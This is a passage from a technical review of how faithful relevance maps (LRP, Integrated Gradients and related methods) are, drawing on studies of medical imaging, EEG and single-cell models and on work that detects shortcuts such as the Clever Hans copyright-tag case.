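Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus, a structure in the temporal lobe, so researchers know roughly where a classifier should find evidence of the disease. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, trained a network to tell patients from healthy controls and used LRP's z-plus-rule to explain its Alzheimer's score. Eitel, Soehler and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI*, applied the epsilon-rule (ε = 0.001) to a network that used FLAIR MRI scans, on which the white-matter lesions of multiple sclerosis appear as bright spots. Nazari, Kluge and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven identification of diagnostically useful extrastriatal signal in dopamine transporter SPECT*, applied LRP to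 SPECT scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects. In Parkinson's disease and some related disorders, less of their tracer collects in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

| | Network | Data | Accuracy on test scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease (Böhle and colleagues) | 3D convolutional, with two fully connected layers | 969 scans of 344 people | 88.0% |
| Multiple sclerosis (Eitel and colleagues) | 3D convolutional, first trained on Alzheimer's scans | 147 people | 87.0% (mean of sensitivity and specificity) |
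| Parkinsonian disorders (Nazari and colleagues) | 3D convolutional | 1,306 scans | 97.0% |

In all three studies, the maps highlighted regions that doctors associate with the disease. For Alzheimer's disease, these included the hippocampus, the amygdala and other parts of the temporal lobe. But Guided Backpropagation, which has failed some weight tests, highlighted mostly the same regions when applied to the same network, so agreement with anatomy did not distinguish the two methods.

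Böhle and colleagues prefer LRP because its maps differed much more between patients and controls. Part of this difference follows from conservation, because LRP distributes the score for Alzheimer's disease, which was typically below 0.5 for controls. If a patient scores 0.9 and a control 0.1, even a rule that spread the score evenly over the whole image would give the patient's hippocampus nine times as much relevance. The contrast confirms that the network separates the two groups, which its accuracy had already shown.

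Among correctly classified patients, relevance in the hippocampus had a correlation of −0.56 with its volume, so a smaller hippocampus tended to receive more relevance. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10. The score could again explain some of the −0.56 correlation, because patients with a smaller hippocampus may have higher scores and thus more relevance everywhere. Dividing the relevance in the hippocampus by the total for the scan would remove that effect.

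The correlation weakened to −0.36 when the researchers gave negative contributions more weight (α = 2, β = 1), and they took this as support for the z-plus-rule. Choosing by plausibility in this way favours a rule that can lose nearly all information about the class even in a six-layer network, as described in the section on randomization.

Agreement with the medical literature is also a weak test of a relevance map. Böhle and colleagues show two patients with very different maps, one with relevance mainly in the temporal lobe and the other with much of it in frontal areas. They suggest that such differences may reflect subtypes of Alzheimer's disease. This is possible, but researchers have linked the disease to temporal, frontal and parietal areas, so both maps would have looked reasonable even if one was wrong.

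Comparing maps with a brain atlas can hide errors too, because an atlas counts only the relevance that falls inside its regions. *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022) applied deep Taylor decomposition to a classifier of scans from 128 Alzheimer's patients and 290 controls. The maps indicated that features outside the brain were crucial to the classifier's decision. The paper proposed using relevance maps to guide the network during training. This may improve the network, but if training rewards relevance inside the brain, finding relevance there is no longer independent evidence of what the network uses.

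Agreement between studies can also be weaker evidence than it seems. The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* reports that studies using LRP and Guided Backpropagation consistently found the hippocampus important for Alzheimer's disease. Two of the studies it lists used MRI scans of 344 people from the same public database, so they probably share any bias in those data.

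Studying multiple sclerosis, Eitel and colleagues found strong positive relevance in the white matter around the back of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Lesions near the front of the ventricles sometimes had negative relevance, and many lesions elsewhere had negative relevance or none. They conclude that the network learned to treat lesions differently depending on their location. The maps are consistent with that, but a direct test would be to fill in a lesion that had negative relevance and check whether the score rises.

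As a check, they also computed gradient times input and got very similar maps, which they say shows that the highlighted areas are robust. This agreement adds little evidence, because with such a small ε the epsilon-rule does almost the same calculation. The two methods are not identical here because the network uses a smooth variant of the ReLU, but they treat neurons with a positive sum in the same way.

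*Patch individual filter layers in CNNs*, another brain MRI study by different researchers, uses yet another setting, the alpha-beta-rule with α = 5 and β = 4, because this worked "well in practice". It mentions the earlier findings on Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis as background, but those studies used different rules, so their findings do not validate this one.

### Overlap with expert outlines

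An expert's outline of a lesion gives a more exact comparison than a brain region. Eitel and colleagues had lesion outlines for every participant and measured the share of positive relevance inside them, which averaged 9.7% for patients and 5.2% for all test participants. Lesions covered only 0.41% of the training scans, so the relevance was disproportionately high in lesions, but about 90% of it was elsewhere even in patients.

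The lesions' brightness may partly explain why relevance concentrates in them. The epsilon-rule is close to gradient times input here, so lesions would receive more relevance than the darker tissue around them even if the gradient were the same everywhere. The lesions' share of the total brightness, or their share of relevance in a network with random weights, would be a better baseline than their share of the volume.

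A brain-tumour study by Rajapaksa and Khalvati (2022), *Relevance maps*, shows how much the score can depend on how researchers turn a map into an outline. Despite its title, the study doesn't use LRP. The researchers divide a 3D scan into regions of similar appearance, called superpixels, then alter one region at a time and record how much the classifier's output changes. The classifier, a 3D ResNet-50, distinguished high-grade from low-grade tumours with an area under the curve of 0.83 on 38 test scans.

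The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

| | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|
| Superpixel method, best grouping for each scan | 0.45 |
| Superpixel method, two highest-ranked regions | 0.34 |
| Superpixel method, highest-ranked region | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM, best threshold for each scan | 0.11 |
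| LIME | 0.06 |

Rajapaksa and Khalvati got 0.45 by using the expert's outline to choose how many of the highest-ranked regions to include for each scan. This is impossible for a new scan with no outline, so 0.31 to 0.34 is a fairer estimate. Grad-CAM also benefited from a threshold chosen with the outline, but its score was low partly because its map had only 6 points along each side, enlarged to 128. None of these scores is evidence about LRP.

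The Dice coefficient also doesn't show what kind of error a map makes. A region that lies entirely inside the tumour and covers a fifth of it scores 2·0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 0.33. A region that contains the whole tumour but is five times as large scores 2·1/(5 + 1), which is also 0.33. The smaller region may correctly identify the part of the tumour that the classifier uses, while the larger one may include much healthy tissue that the classifier ignores.

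Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, computed 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps for three networks: DenseNet-121, ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and the transformer Swin-B. They compared the maps with boxes that at least two of three radiologists had agreed on. Even for correct predictions, the highest score on their measure of how much attribution fell inside the boxes was 0.153.

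Integrated Gradients put 71% of the attribution inside the object in the artificial scenes of CLEVR-XAI. The lower figure for X-rays could mean that the method works less well on them, that the networks use information outside the boxes, or that the boxes are too coarse. The overlap alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Why landing on the lesion is not enough

Researchers who use outlines to validate a method rely on an argument like this:

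1. The lesion contains the evidence for the diagnosis.
2. The network makes accurate diagnoses, so it uses that evidence.
3. The map highlights the lesion.
4. So the map shows what the network uses.

Step 2 fails when the image contains other information about the diagnosis. If a network relies on side markers, like those in the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues, a faithful map should fall at least partly outside the lungs, which would lower its outline score.

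Step 4 fails when a map highlights the lesion for some other reason. Lesions often have edges or are unusually bright, so a map that follows edges or brightness may highlight them whatever the network computes. A separate program trained to outline lesions would probably score better than any attribution method, but its output would contain no information about the classifier.

A simple calculation shows how little the overlap can prove. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a map is faithful or merely follows edges, and that the network uses the lesion with a probability of 70% and otherwise uses only the marker. A faithful map highlights the lesion only if the network uses it, while an edge-following map highlights it 90% of the time. If the map highlights the lesion, the probability that it is faithful becomes

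0.5·0.7 / (0.5·0.7 + 0.5·0.9) = 0.44

so the apparently good result has slightly lowered it. The outcome is different if the auditor already knows from an experiment what the network uses.

| What the auditor knows about the network | Map highlights the lesion | Probability that the map is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the lesion with 70% probability | Yes | 44% |
| Uses the lesion | Yes | 53% |
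| Uses only the marker | No | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an unfaithful map would usually highlight the lesion anyway. A sound network is then a much weaker test of a map than a flawed one. In a real example, DeGrave and colleagues confirmed by swapping markers that the network depended on the unexpected places the maps highlighted.

### Removing the expected evidence

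Several studies removed the region expected to contain the evidence. Eitel and colleagues replaced each lesion with the average intensity of nearby healthy white matter and retrained the network on the filled scans. The area under the curve fell only from 0.961 to 0.909. The retrained network still identified 92% of the patients but labelled about half of the controls as patients.

The scans therefore contain a lot of information about the diagnosis outside the lesions, so relevance in those areas is not necessarily an error. Some of this information may be unrelated to the disease. The patients were on average five years older than the controls, and age also changes the brain. Filling the lesions may also leave traces. The median lesion volume was 5.1 ml in patients and 0.09 ml in controls, so patients' scans contained far more artificially smooth tissue, which a network could learn to detect.

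After the researchers filled the lesions, relevance moved away from regions that usually contain many lesions and towards the corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain. We would expect this from a faithful map but, as with ROAR, it does not show how much the original network relied on lesions. Running the original network on the filled scans would have measured that, and the researchers could then have checked whether the lesions with the most relevance had the largest effects on its output.

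They also compared maps before and after training. With random weights, the network's average map contained only a few scattered points with tiny values. After training on Alzheimer's scans alone, the map was diffuse, and after further training on multiple sclerosis scans, it had distinct clusters. The map therefore depends on training. But two maps with similar patterns can look different just because one has larger values, so a comparison after rescaling would be more convincing.

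The SPECT study has an unusually clear standard for judging LRP maps, because an experienced reader labelled each scan by whether tracer uptake in the striatum looked reduced. The label therefore depends on the striatum by definition. LRP gave the highest relevance to parts of the striatum. Nazari and colleagues then trained separate networks on the striatum alone and on scans without it. Accuracy was 97.0% with the full scan, 95.7% with the striatum alone and 69.3% without the striatum. This is some of the better evidence here that an LRP map highlighted the right region, although the last two accuracies come from different networks than the one LRP explained.

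The researchers were more interested in the relevance outside the striatum, which appeared in areas including the insula, the amygdala and parts of the frontal lobe. They suggest that uptake there could help with diagnosis, but their own checks support this only weakly. The difference between 97.0% and 95.7% is about four of the 300 test scans. When they compared uptake in the highlighted regions directly, only the insula still differed significantly between normal and reduced test scans. Insular uptake separated the two groups poorly, with an area under the curve of 0.62 on the side they examined.

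Two other highlighted regions, in the pons and the upper frontal lobe, showed no significant association with the label even in the training scans. The network may have used them as suppressors, or the map may be wrong there. The labels record how the striatum looked, not which disease the patient had, so they cannot show that the insula adds information about the disease.

*Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* reports on an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed most of the lungs from X-rays and trained networks to identify each image's source data set. The networks were highly accurate. The paper accepts that this proves bias in the data, but argues that a network may rely less on traces of the source data set when the lungs are visible. The objection is fair, because a network trained on images without lungs has only those traces to use.

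As a remedy, the study used one network to outline the lungs and blank out the rest of each X-ray, then classified the result with a DenseNet-201. Another DenseNet-201 classified the full X-rays for comparison. On 150 X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images, the lung-only method classified 118 correctly and the full-image method 111. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely (69.5% to 82.6% and 64.6% to 78.6%), so isolating the lungs may have helped, but the test is too small to establish it.

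LRP maps appeared to explain the difference. In an example from the external test set, the network without segmentation had relevance outside the lungs, while the network with segmentation had almost none there. The second result is expected, because segmentation had already removed most of the image outside the lungs. The researchers ran LRP only through the classifier, so anything outside the lungs that affected the shape of the lung outline could still have influenced the diagnosis without appearing on the map.

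### Convincing maps of wrong answers

An attribution map can highlight a real abnormality even when the network's diagnosis is wrong, so such a map does not confirm the diagnosis in a pre-deployment review. Zain and colleagues examined the networks' errors, including false positives in which the X-ray did contain an abnormality but the network named the wrong one. In these cases, Integrated Gradients concentrated on real abnormal areas more than the study's chance baseline predicted, by a pooled difference of 9.8%.

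They also classed each missed finding as "attentive" if the map highlighted its area and "blind" if not. For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The heart fills a large part of a chest X-ray, so a map may easily overlap with it. Even so, the results agree with those of Chapagai and colleagues, who found that attribution was as concentrated on the chest for wrong findings as for right ones.

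Such maps may still be faithful to the network, because a network can use the correct area and still reach the wrong diagnosis. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap with the boxes should not count as evidence that a diagnosis is correct, and their data support this.

They also tested the maps by randomizing the networks' weights. The correlation between the old and new maps was 0.51 for DenseNet-121, 0.26 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.16 for Swin-B, and they judged that DenseNet-121 marginally failed. The same attribution method gave different results on three networks trained for the same task. The marginal failure is a reason for caution with the DenseNet-121 maps, but it does not prove that they are unfaithful.

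The study used one public data set and only Integrated Gradients. Its selection of predictions also left out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis, which are clinically important findings. The study does not show how often LRP would produce a convincing map of a wrong answer. But its way of examining errors works with any attribution method, and an auditor could repeat it with LRP.

### Comparison with clinicians

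Radiologists' judgements can also serve as a reference. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* compares LRP maps with the Brixia score, for which a radiologist divides the lungs into six zones and rates the severity of COVID-19 in each from 0 to 3. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose with the overall score, and relevance was generally higher in the zones the radiologists had rated more severe. The study concludes that radiologists and the network use the same signs.

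That conclusion rests on three X-rays of one 72-year-old man, all from the training set. The network misclassified the first as normal. In the third, one zone had the highest possible severity but negative relevance for COVID-19. The researchers explain that the network associated this zone with pneumonia, since it had strong positive relevance in the map for that class. They may be right, but the network's attribution would still conflict with the radiologists' assessment of the zone. The researchers had also chosen their combination of LRP rules because it gave more interpretable maps, which makes agreement with human readers more likely.

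Few researchers have studied whether maps help clinicians in practice. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found only one clinician-centred evaluation of explanations. Their count is only a rough guide, because the published text still contains a note to check the search numbers before resubmission.

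A useful reader study would include both correct and incorrect predictions and measure whether clinicians detect more of the errors with the map than without it. Asking clinicians only whether the map looks reasonable would measure its plausibility. Even if the map improved error detection, the study would not show that the map is faithful, since an unfaithful map could help by drawing attention to a lesion the clinician had overlooked.

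### Whole slides in pathology

A digital image of a pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for most networks to process at once. Software therefore cuts the image into tiles, converts each tile into a list of numbers and combines the lists into one score for the slide. In multiple instance learning, the training data include a label for each slide but none for its tiles. An auditor wants to know which tiles produced the score.

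Many of these models combine tiles using attention weights, which researchers often draw as a heatmap. A weight shows how strongly a tile counted, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. Suppose one tile has a weight of 0.6 and evidence of −1 for cancer, while another has a weight of 0.4 and evidence of 4. The score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 4 = 1. The attention map ranks the first tile higher even though that tile lowers the score. If LRP treats the weights as constants, it assigns the tiles relevances of −0.6 and 1.6, which have the correct signs.

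Treating the weights as constant still leaves out part of the effect, as it did with the lung and marker patches in the section on transformers. Without the first tile, the second would get all the weight and the score would rise to 4, so the leave-one-out effect of the first tile is −3, not −0.6.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 studies and recommends methods according to the question an explanation has to answer. To measure how much each feature contributed, it recommends LRP, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. For slide-level models, it recommends xMIL-LRP, a version of LRP that passes relevance back through the step that combines the tiles. It states that none of these methods is enough to establish whether a region influences the output, and that researchers must alter the region and measure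 the change.

They also make a distinction similar to the one between faithfulness and plausibility. "Causal validity" means that changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, while "causability" means that the explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding. According to Innani and colleagues, only a few pathology studies test the effect on the model, the clinical meaning of the features and the consistency of explanations between hospitals together.

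Their practical advice fits the evidence in the earlier sections. Researchers should report the propagation rules and avoid covering tissue with black or solid colours. Blurring, filling with neighbouring tissue or changing the stain slightly gives more realistic images. Researchers should also present at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and describe where they disagree. Using both types guards against the problem in the multiple sclerosis study, where the second method was almost the same as the first.

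A tumour may cover hundreds of tiles that carry much the same evidence, so the auditor should remove tiles in groups, such as all those with a pen mark or all those with tumour. The auditor should then compare the effect with that of removing the same number of other tiles.

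## Whether medical results carry over to other data and models

Suppose the supplier of the chest X-ray classifier defends its relevance maps by citing the Alzheimer's study by Böhle and colleagues. The defence amounts to this argument:

1. LRP's z-plus-rule gave accurate maps of a network that detects Alzheimer's disease.
2. Whatever made the rule work there is also present in the chest X-ray classifier.
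3. So the rule gives accurate maps of that classifier too.

The Alzheimer's study mainly showed that its relevance maps agreed with known anatomy, which is weak evidence that the maps were accurate. Even if they were, the result would carry over to another setting only if the two were alike in the ways that matter. They may differ in how many possible answers the model chooses among, where the evidence lies, whether experts can outline that evidence, which architecture and propagation rules are used, and what it means to remove a feature.

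### Competing answers

Sixt and colleagues suggest that class-insensitive z-plus maps may do little harm in Alzheimer's disease, because local features are enough for the diagnosis and the evidence does not conflict. If every sign of shrinkage raises the same score, a map that mostly reflects the lower layers can still be right. This reasoning carries over to a new setting only if both conditions hold there.

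A photograph of a cat and a dog does not meet these conditions. The cat is evidence for the class "cat" and against the class "dog", so a faithful map has to change with the class it explains. The chest X-ray classifier is closer to this case than to the Alzheimer's case, because a radiograph can show signs of both COVID-19 and pneumonia.

Text has the same problem when one word negates another. Let g be 1 if a review contains "good" and n be 1 if it contains "not", and let

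h1 = ReLU(g)

h2 = ReLU(g + n − 1)

f = h1 − 2·h2

where a positive f means a favourable review. The neuron h2 switches on only when both words are present, so "good" scores 1 and "not good" scores −1. For "not good", the attributions are:

| | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | −2 | −1 |
| Z-plus-rule | 0 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out effect | −2 | −1 |

The z-plus-rule follows only the positive contribution, which comes from h1, so it traces the unfavourable score entirely to "good" and gives "not" no relevance. If the network had a separate logit for unfavourable reviews, equal to −f, the rule would give each word 0.5. Whether "not" appears on the map therefore depends on which output the auditor explains. A network that only adds up signs of shrinkage has no neuron like h2, so good maps of that network would not reveal this problem.

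### Where the evidence lies and who can outline it

The hippocampus is a small structure in a known place, so in a convolutional network even a propagation rule that loses information about the class can show roughly where the evidence is. A rough location is less useful when the evidence is spread across the whole input.

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, trained a network to detect damage in photographs of barley grains. One type of damage, a fungal infection called pink fusarium, often turns the whole grain pinkish. An attribution map that highlights the whole grain may be correct, but it does not show whether the network responded to the colour, the texture or the shape.

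Such evidence is also hard to outline. If a grain is damaged by losing part of its husk, an expert could mark the bare area or only its border, and could also include the intact husk, because recognising damage requires knowing what a normal grain looks like. A faithful map could get a poor overlap score just because the expert outlined a different area.

Overlap with outlines measures only how plausible a map is, so losing them matters less than it may seem. But outlines help an analyst notice when a map highlights unexpected places. Without an expectation of where the relevance should fall, an analyst can find a biological explanation for almost any pattern.

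In the barley study, Tětková and colleagues also report that published settings for explanation methods "do not work on dissimilar images", and three LRP composites gave different maps of the same grain. No method ranked best on every metric. When there is little time for testing, they suggest averaging the maps of several methods, because the average did better than a randomly chosen method on many metrics. Before averaging, they convert each map's values to a normal distribution with mean zero, which keeps the order of the pixels but can change the sign of their values. A z-plus map with only positive relevance would come out about half negative, so an auditor could not use the averaged map to tell evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

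### A new architecture needs new rules

Z-plus maps lose information about the class more slowly in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones. A credit-scoring network that takes a table of numbers usually has no convolutional layers, so its maps could lose this information sooner than those of a brain-scan network of the same depth. Sixt and colleagues expect the same problem in recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time, because unrolling the steps turns such a network into a deep feed-forward one. They note that researchers still need to measure how quickly the problem develops.

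Older LRP rules may not run on transformers. For this reason, *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of convolutional networks and vision transformers, left out the standard LRP implementation in Captum, a software library for attribution methods. Transformers then need new rules, and Sarpong and Commey warn that custom rules can break implementation invariance, so that two networks with identical outputs get different relevance maps.

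A larger benchmark shows how much LRP's standing can vary. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 explanation methods on photographs and other images, 3D medical scans, and point clouds, which describe the surface of an object. Only 14 of the methods work on convolutional networks. LRP's average ranks for faithfulness were as follows, where 1 is best:

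| | Images | Medical scans | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks (14 methods) | 11.5 | 12 | 5 |
| Transformers (17 methods) | 16.5 | 13 | 13.5 |

These ranks conflict with the pixel-flipping benchmark described earlier, in which an LRP rule came first on every network. The choice of rules may explain part of the conflict, since Klein and colleagues used the epsilon-, gamma- and z-plus-rules, depending on the architecture, and do not list AttnLRP. They also chose the settings qualitatively, whereas the other benchmark tuned them with a faithfulness test. For several methods, including DeepLIFT and gradient times input, the metrics' rankings of image explanations agreed significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases. An auditor can't predict from either benchmark how well LRP will do on another network.

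The claim that LRP works on brain scans combines results from different versions of the method. Higgs and colleagues argue that the choice of rule for each layer needs a justification, but the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) finds that brain-imaging studies used different rules "with less obvious justification".

### What it means to remove a feature

A perturbation test from medical imaging also needs a new definition of removal when it is applied to other kinds of data. In text, deleting "not" from "not good" leaves a normal phrase with the opposite meaning, while masking it leaves a gap. In gene activity data, zero is a possible measurement because many genes are inactive in a given cell, but it may be very unusual for a particular gene. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods* (2026), which covers models that predict cancer survival from gene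 activity, uses the average of the training patients rather than zero as the reference for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

The choice of reference value can reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a risk model gives a gene a weight of 0.5, and a patient's level is 2 while the average is 6. The gene contributes 0.5·2 = 1 to the risk score relative to a level of zero, but 0.5·(2 − 6) = −2 relative to the average. LRP-0 gives the first number, but a doctor who wants to know why this patient differs from others needs the second.

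In a time series, a tester can remove a stretch of time or a whole channel. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) removes stretches of time from recordings made by electrodes inside the brain. The researchers averaged the LRP maps for each class, divided the three seconds of recording into windows of 100 milliseconds and ranked the windows by relevance. They then replaced the top one, two, three or five windows in every recording with each channel's average over time. This lowered the probability of the target class more than replacing random windows did. The result supports the timing shown in the average map, but it doesn't validate the map of any single recording, because every recording in a class had the same ranking. It also doesn't test whether the map identifies the right electrodes.

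Some tests may not distinguish between methods in a new setting. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports scores close to zero on one measure of faithfulness and attributes them to noise in tests that cover parts of an image. It recommends replacing the covered parts with content that resembles real data.

### A test on brain recordings

In *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses*, Meyer zu Bexten, Scherf and colleagues (2026) tested LRP on electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. The model, LaBraM, is a transformer pretrained on 2,500 hours of EEG. They used AttnLRP for the transformer layers, the gamma-rule with γ = 0.25 for the early convolutional layers and the w²-rule at the input.

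They began with a task where they could predict which electrodes should receive the most relevance. The heart's electrical activity reaches the scalp, most strongly at the electrodes nearest the heart. The researchers trained the model to detect the peak of each heartbeat from the EEG alone, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 75%, where 50% is chance. In all five training runs, the relevance was concentrated at Iz, the electrode closest to the heart, low on the back of the head.

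Iz is the right place, but the heartbeat signal is also largest there. A map that mainly followed the size of the signal might highlight Iz regardless of what the model had learned. A comparison with random weights would help rule this out.

The sign of the relevance also flipped between runs, so the researchers interpret only its size. Averaging may be the cause, because the model's logit is positive when it detects a peak and negative when it doesn't, and the average map combines both cases. If the electrode Iz has a relevance of 3 for peaks and −2 otherwise, the average is 0.5. In another run the values could be 2 and −3, which average to −0.5 although the model uses the electrode in much the same way. Averaging the maps separately for each decision would avoid this.

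For a perturbation test, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues used a different task, in which the model had to identify which fist a person was clenching or imagining clenching. They took the best of five training runs and replaced the signals from ten electrodes, one after another, with an average signal value. Preprocessing had already subtracted the average across electrodes, so this value should be close to zero, making each replaced signal almost a flat line.

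The model outputs one logit, whose sign gives the decision. Removing the evidence for a negative decision should raise the logit, so the researchers reversed the order of removal and the sign of the score for negative decisions. For example, a change from −2 to −0.5 counts as 1.5 in the expected direction. The scores below are averages over 596 test recordings, and higher is better.

| Order of removal | Average score | Standard deviation |
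|---|---|---|
| LRP, separate map for each recording | 0.804 | 0.860 |
| Gradient times input, separate map for each recording | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| LRP, one aggregate map | 0.393 | 0.815 |
| Gradient times input, one aggregate map | 0.096 | 0.322 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.271 |

This is good evidence that LRP found electrodes that mattered to this model. The separate maps were ranked by signed relevance, so their high score also gives some support to the signs, which the pixel-flipping benchmark could not do. The aggregate map did about half as well, probably in part because people's recordings differ. The researchers also ranked it by absolute relevance, which may explain some of the gap. The standard deviations are large, so a good average is a poor guide to how well the method works on a particular recording, and the test covers only one trained model.

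The maps also suggested that models for the fist task might be using eye movements. Three of the five runs performed close to chance, and in runs that failed to generalise, the relevance tended to be near the eyes. The experiment had shown its targets on the left or right of a screen, so eye movements could reveal the side. Even the successful runs relied on electrodes closer to brain areas for eye movement than to those for the hand. The researchers trained 20 new models without ten of these electrodes, and the median balanced accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 73.6% for 20 models with all the electrodes. The excluded electrodes therefore carry useful information, but the test doesn't establish whether it comes from eye movements.

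### A test on single cells

*Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues, 2026) applies LRP to three models that predict a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Two are language models, Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B, which receive the cell as a list of gene names sorted from most to least active. The third, scGPT, receives each gene's name and its measured activity.

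The researchers altered genes in order of attributed relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The score is the difference between the areas under the two output curves, and higher is better. A negative score means that altering the supposedly least relevant genes lowered the output more.

| | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
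| LRP, AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

They used this test to choose the rules for each model. For Gemma2, they treated attention weights as constant and used a rule that halves relevance at multiplicative gates. For Pythia and scGPT, they used AttnLRP. They held the normalisation factors constant in all three models, but used the epsilon-rule only in the two language models. Calling all three configurations "LRP" leaves out most of what someone would need to reproduce them.

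Integrated Gradients shows that a method that does well on one model can fail on another. It did almost as well as LRP on Pythia but much worse than a random order on scGPT. LRP did well on all three models, which is some reason to try it first on a fourth. The evidence for changing its attention rule from model to model is weaker. The two versions differ by only 0.09 to 0.19, and the scores were published without margins of error. The researchers also chose the rules using the same test whose results they report, which slightly favours LRP. Still, You and colleagues found a similar reversal between single sentences and long film reviews.

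Cell types also differ from Alzheimer's disease because closely related types can share the genes biologists use to recognise them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues examined four pairs of such types and explained the difference between the two logits in each pair. They used an extension of LRP that assigns relevance to combinations of genes. It gave the shared genes almost no relevance on their own, and most of their relevance came from interactions with the other genes in the cell. Local features are apparently not enough to distinguish these types, so a rule that relies on them being enough would be a poor choice here.

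The same researchers also tested LRP on a model that predicts how a cell changes when an experimenter alters one gene. They removed the input that identifies the altered gene, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes fell from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance LRP assigned to that input agreed well with how much the model's output changed when it was removed (absolute rank correlation 0.814). This is strong evidence that LRP measured the model's dependence on that input, but not that it ranked the individual genes correctly.

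This model was trained on artificial data, so the direct links between genes were known. In one test, LRP was scored against only a few of these links, because a biologist would also have incomplete knowledge. It recovered them better than it recovered randomly chosen targets, but no better than it recovered links in random networks where every gene kept its original number of links. Genes that changed a lot received high relevance whether or not the altered gene controlled them directly. The comparison with random targets alone would have made it seem that LRP had found the true links.

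### What to reuse and what to measure again

The test procedure carries over to new data and models, with a suitable definition of removal. A rule that did well on a similar network is a reasonable starting point. Its faithfulness score, its best settings and the reliability of its signs do not carry over, and neither does its ability to distinguish classes. Before relying on maps in a new setting, an auditor should:

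1. Decide what removing a feature means for the claim in question, and choose at least two replacements that could occur in real data.
2. Confirm that the software has a suitable rule for every operation in the network, and record the rules, their settings and the software version.
3. Compare the maps for competing outputs on inputs that contain evidence for both, such as radiographs with signs of two diseases or sentences with a negation.
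4. Choose among a few rules with a perturbation test on one set of inputs, then score the chosen rule on another set. The comparison should include gradient times input and a random order that removes pieces of the same size and kind.
5. Remove features with positive relevance and features with negative relevance separately, to check that the output moves in the direction each sign implies.
6. Plant a feature in the training data, train a copy of the model, confirm by intervention that the copy uses the feature, and check that the map highlights it.

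## Finding shortcuts with relevance maps

LRP became known as an audit tool through a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied LRP to two classifiers of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by statistics of its small patches and has its own LRP rules. Both were very accurate on the test images.

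The neural network's relevance lay mostly on the horse and rider. For some horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay instead on a line of text in the lower left corner that named the image's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". A cut can lower a score just by damaging the image, but the neural network serves as a control for this, and damage alone is unlikely to make a classifier label a car as a horse. The researchers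 used the map to choose what to edit, and the edits provide the strong evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag.

An auditor may want to discover an unsuspected shortcut, confirm a suspected one, or show that none exists. Relevance maps are much better evidence for some of these tasks than for others.

### Sorting thousands of maps

The tag was easy to see on the map of a tagged photograph, but four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. Ten horse maps chosen at random have an 11% chance (0.8^10) of all coming from untagged photographs. If a shortcut occurs in 1% of the images, the chance of missing it in 100 maps is 37%.

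Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sorts the maps so that a person can look at a few groups instead:

1. Compute the relevance map of every image for the class of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to each other, and link each map to its nearest neighbours.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links to estimate how many separate groups it contains.
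5. Divide the maps into groups, look at the images in each, and investigate any group whose relevance lies in an unexpected place.

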